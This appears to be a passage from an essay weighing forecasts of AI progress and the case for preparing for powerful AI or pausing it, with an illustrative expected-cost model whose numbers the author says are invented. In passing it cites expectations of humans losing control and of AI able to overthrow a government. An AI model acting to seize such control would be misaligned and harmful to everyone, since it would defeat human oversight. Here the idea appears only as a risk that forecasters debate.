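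In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when computing power is fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it can.

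Erdil does not predict a plateau. He expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He thinks it is too early to pause, but agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a workable plan. A 20% chance of something so drastic within about two years is high enough to call for one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are often counted among the sceptics, also make an argument that doesn't depend on a plateau. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, but think that organisations, laws and habits will determine how fast it changes society. When GPT-5 disappointed people, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as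 normal technology* (2025) that anyone who came to agree with them because of the disappointment might have misunderstood their thesis.

Their position has since become more conditional. In the July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb AI harms that were not prevented.

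Narayanan and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about what happens after AI capability crosses a threshold, so another doubling of METR's time horizon would not settle their dispute. If superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027, Lifland would expect humans to risk losing control soon afterwards, while Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The same trend as good news

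Optimists about AI's benefits rely on continued progress too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so faster progress might have saved him. But Amodei also writes that companies must slow down, because AI has been advancing too fast since the summer for work on its risks to keep up.

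The medical forecast depends on more than better models. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 8.4 years, and even instant discovery would leave eight. Kapoor and colleagues raise this bottleneck, but they also ask whether computer simulation and new rules could make testing faster. Amodei's date is plausible only if something like this happens, and we can't tell from capability trends whether it will.

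### When being unprepared costs more

Some people argue for precautions even if a plateau is likely, because preparing for powerful AI that never comes would waste some effort, while being unprepared for powerful AI that does come could do enormous damage. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation.

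Let $p$ be the chance that the trend continues to a dangerous level, $L$ the loss if it does and nobody has prepared, $e$ the share of that loss that preparation prevents, and $c$ the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile when

$$p\,e\,L > c$$

Suppose a plateau is 80% likely, so $p$ is 0.2. Suppose also that the loss is 100, and that preparation costs 5 and prevents half of the loss. The table also includes a pause that has the same direct cost and gives the same protection, but delays benefits worth 30 if the trend would have continued.

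| | Cost if AI plateaus (80%) | Cost if the trend continues (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Prepare | 5 | 55 | 15 |
| Pause | 5 | 85 | 21 |

Preparing is best, although a plateau is four times as likely as not. It would remain better than doing nothing as long as the chance of continuation was above 10%. The pause comes out slightly worse than doing nothing, because the trend that brings the danger also brings the benefits. If the pause delayed benefits worth $b$, it would be worthwhile only when

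$$p\,(eL - b) > c$$

When $b$ is larger than $eL$, no value of $p$ justifies the pause, however certain the trend is. A pause might also prevent more than half of the loss, which would strengthen the case for it. The numbers are invented, but they show that two people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about what to do.

Lifland and Amodei do roughly that. Both expect rapid progress and want it slower, but they disagree about a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants one as soon as possible. He thinks safety needs many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and hopes that a pause would persuade China to negotiate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he worries about losing AI's benefits and about authoritarian states building powerful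 AI first. Amodei also argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being a fixed probability. If so, $e$ could be large without a pause.

A pause has drawbacks besides delaying medical advances. On a panel described in Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, and the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Grace thinks people overrate the danger that development would never restart, since they would not forget a technology with such large benefits. This argument addresses the fear of a permanent pause, but not Hodak's objection about enforcement.

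Preparing for the wrong future can harm individuals too. Narayanan warns that people who expect AI to replace them may rush to build wealth and neglect their skills. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, they will have wasted the best time to learn. The argument that one mistake would do more harm than the other therefore works best for precautions that help either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if AI takes longer.

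The argument can also justify too much. If $L$ is human extinction and its value is practically unlimited, almost any probability justifies almost any precaution, and the trend no longer matters. Advocates of drastic measures usually avoid this by arguing that the probability is high. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models from theft. With a probability that high, the case for drastic measures depends much less on the value assigned to extinction.

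### Who has to prove what?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander places the burden of proof on people who say AI will never reach some frightening level. He asks those who have a model of AI progress what it is, whether it includes the growth of data centres and algorithms, and where it differs from existing models. He asks those without a model why they don't follow Lindy's law.

These questions are fair to someone who says "never", but less fair to someone who says only that a forecast for 2035 is unreliable, because Alexander's own rule gives a trend lower odds the further it is projected. Under the rule, a seven-year trend has an 88% chance of lasting one more year, 50% for seven and 33% for fourteen. So someone who expects the trend to stop next year should explain why, and someone who projects it more than seven years ahead should explain why it will continue. For the faster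 trend that began in 2024, any projection beyond two years needs that explanation. The rule gives the projection by O'Neill and colleagues to the end of 2030 a 57% chance, without allowing for the fact that people chose this trend because it had already lasted.

Lindy's law only addresses how long a trend will continue. Anyone who uses the trend to support a warning or a promise still has to explain why a particular level of capability is frightening or wonderful, and what would follow when AI reached it.
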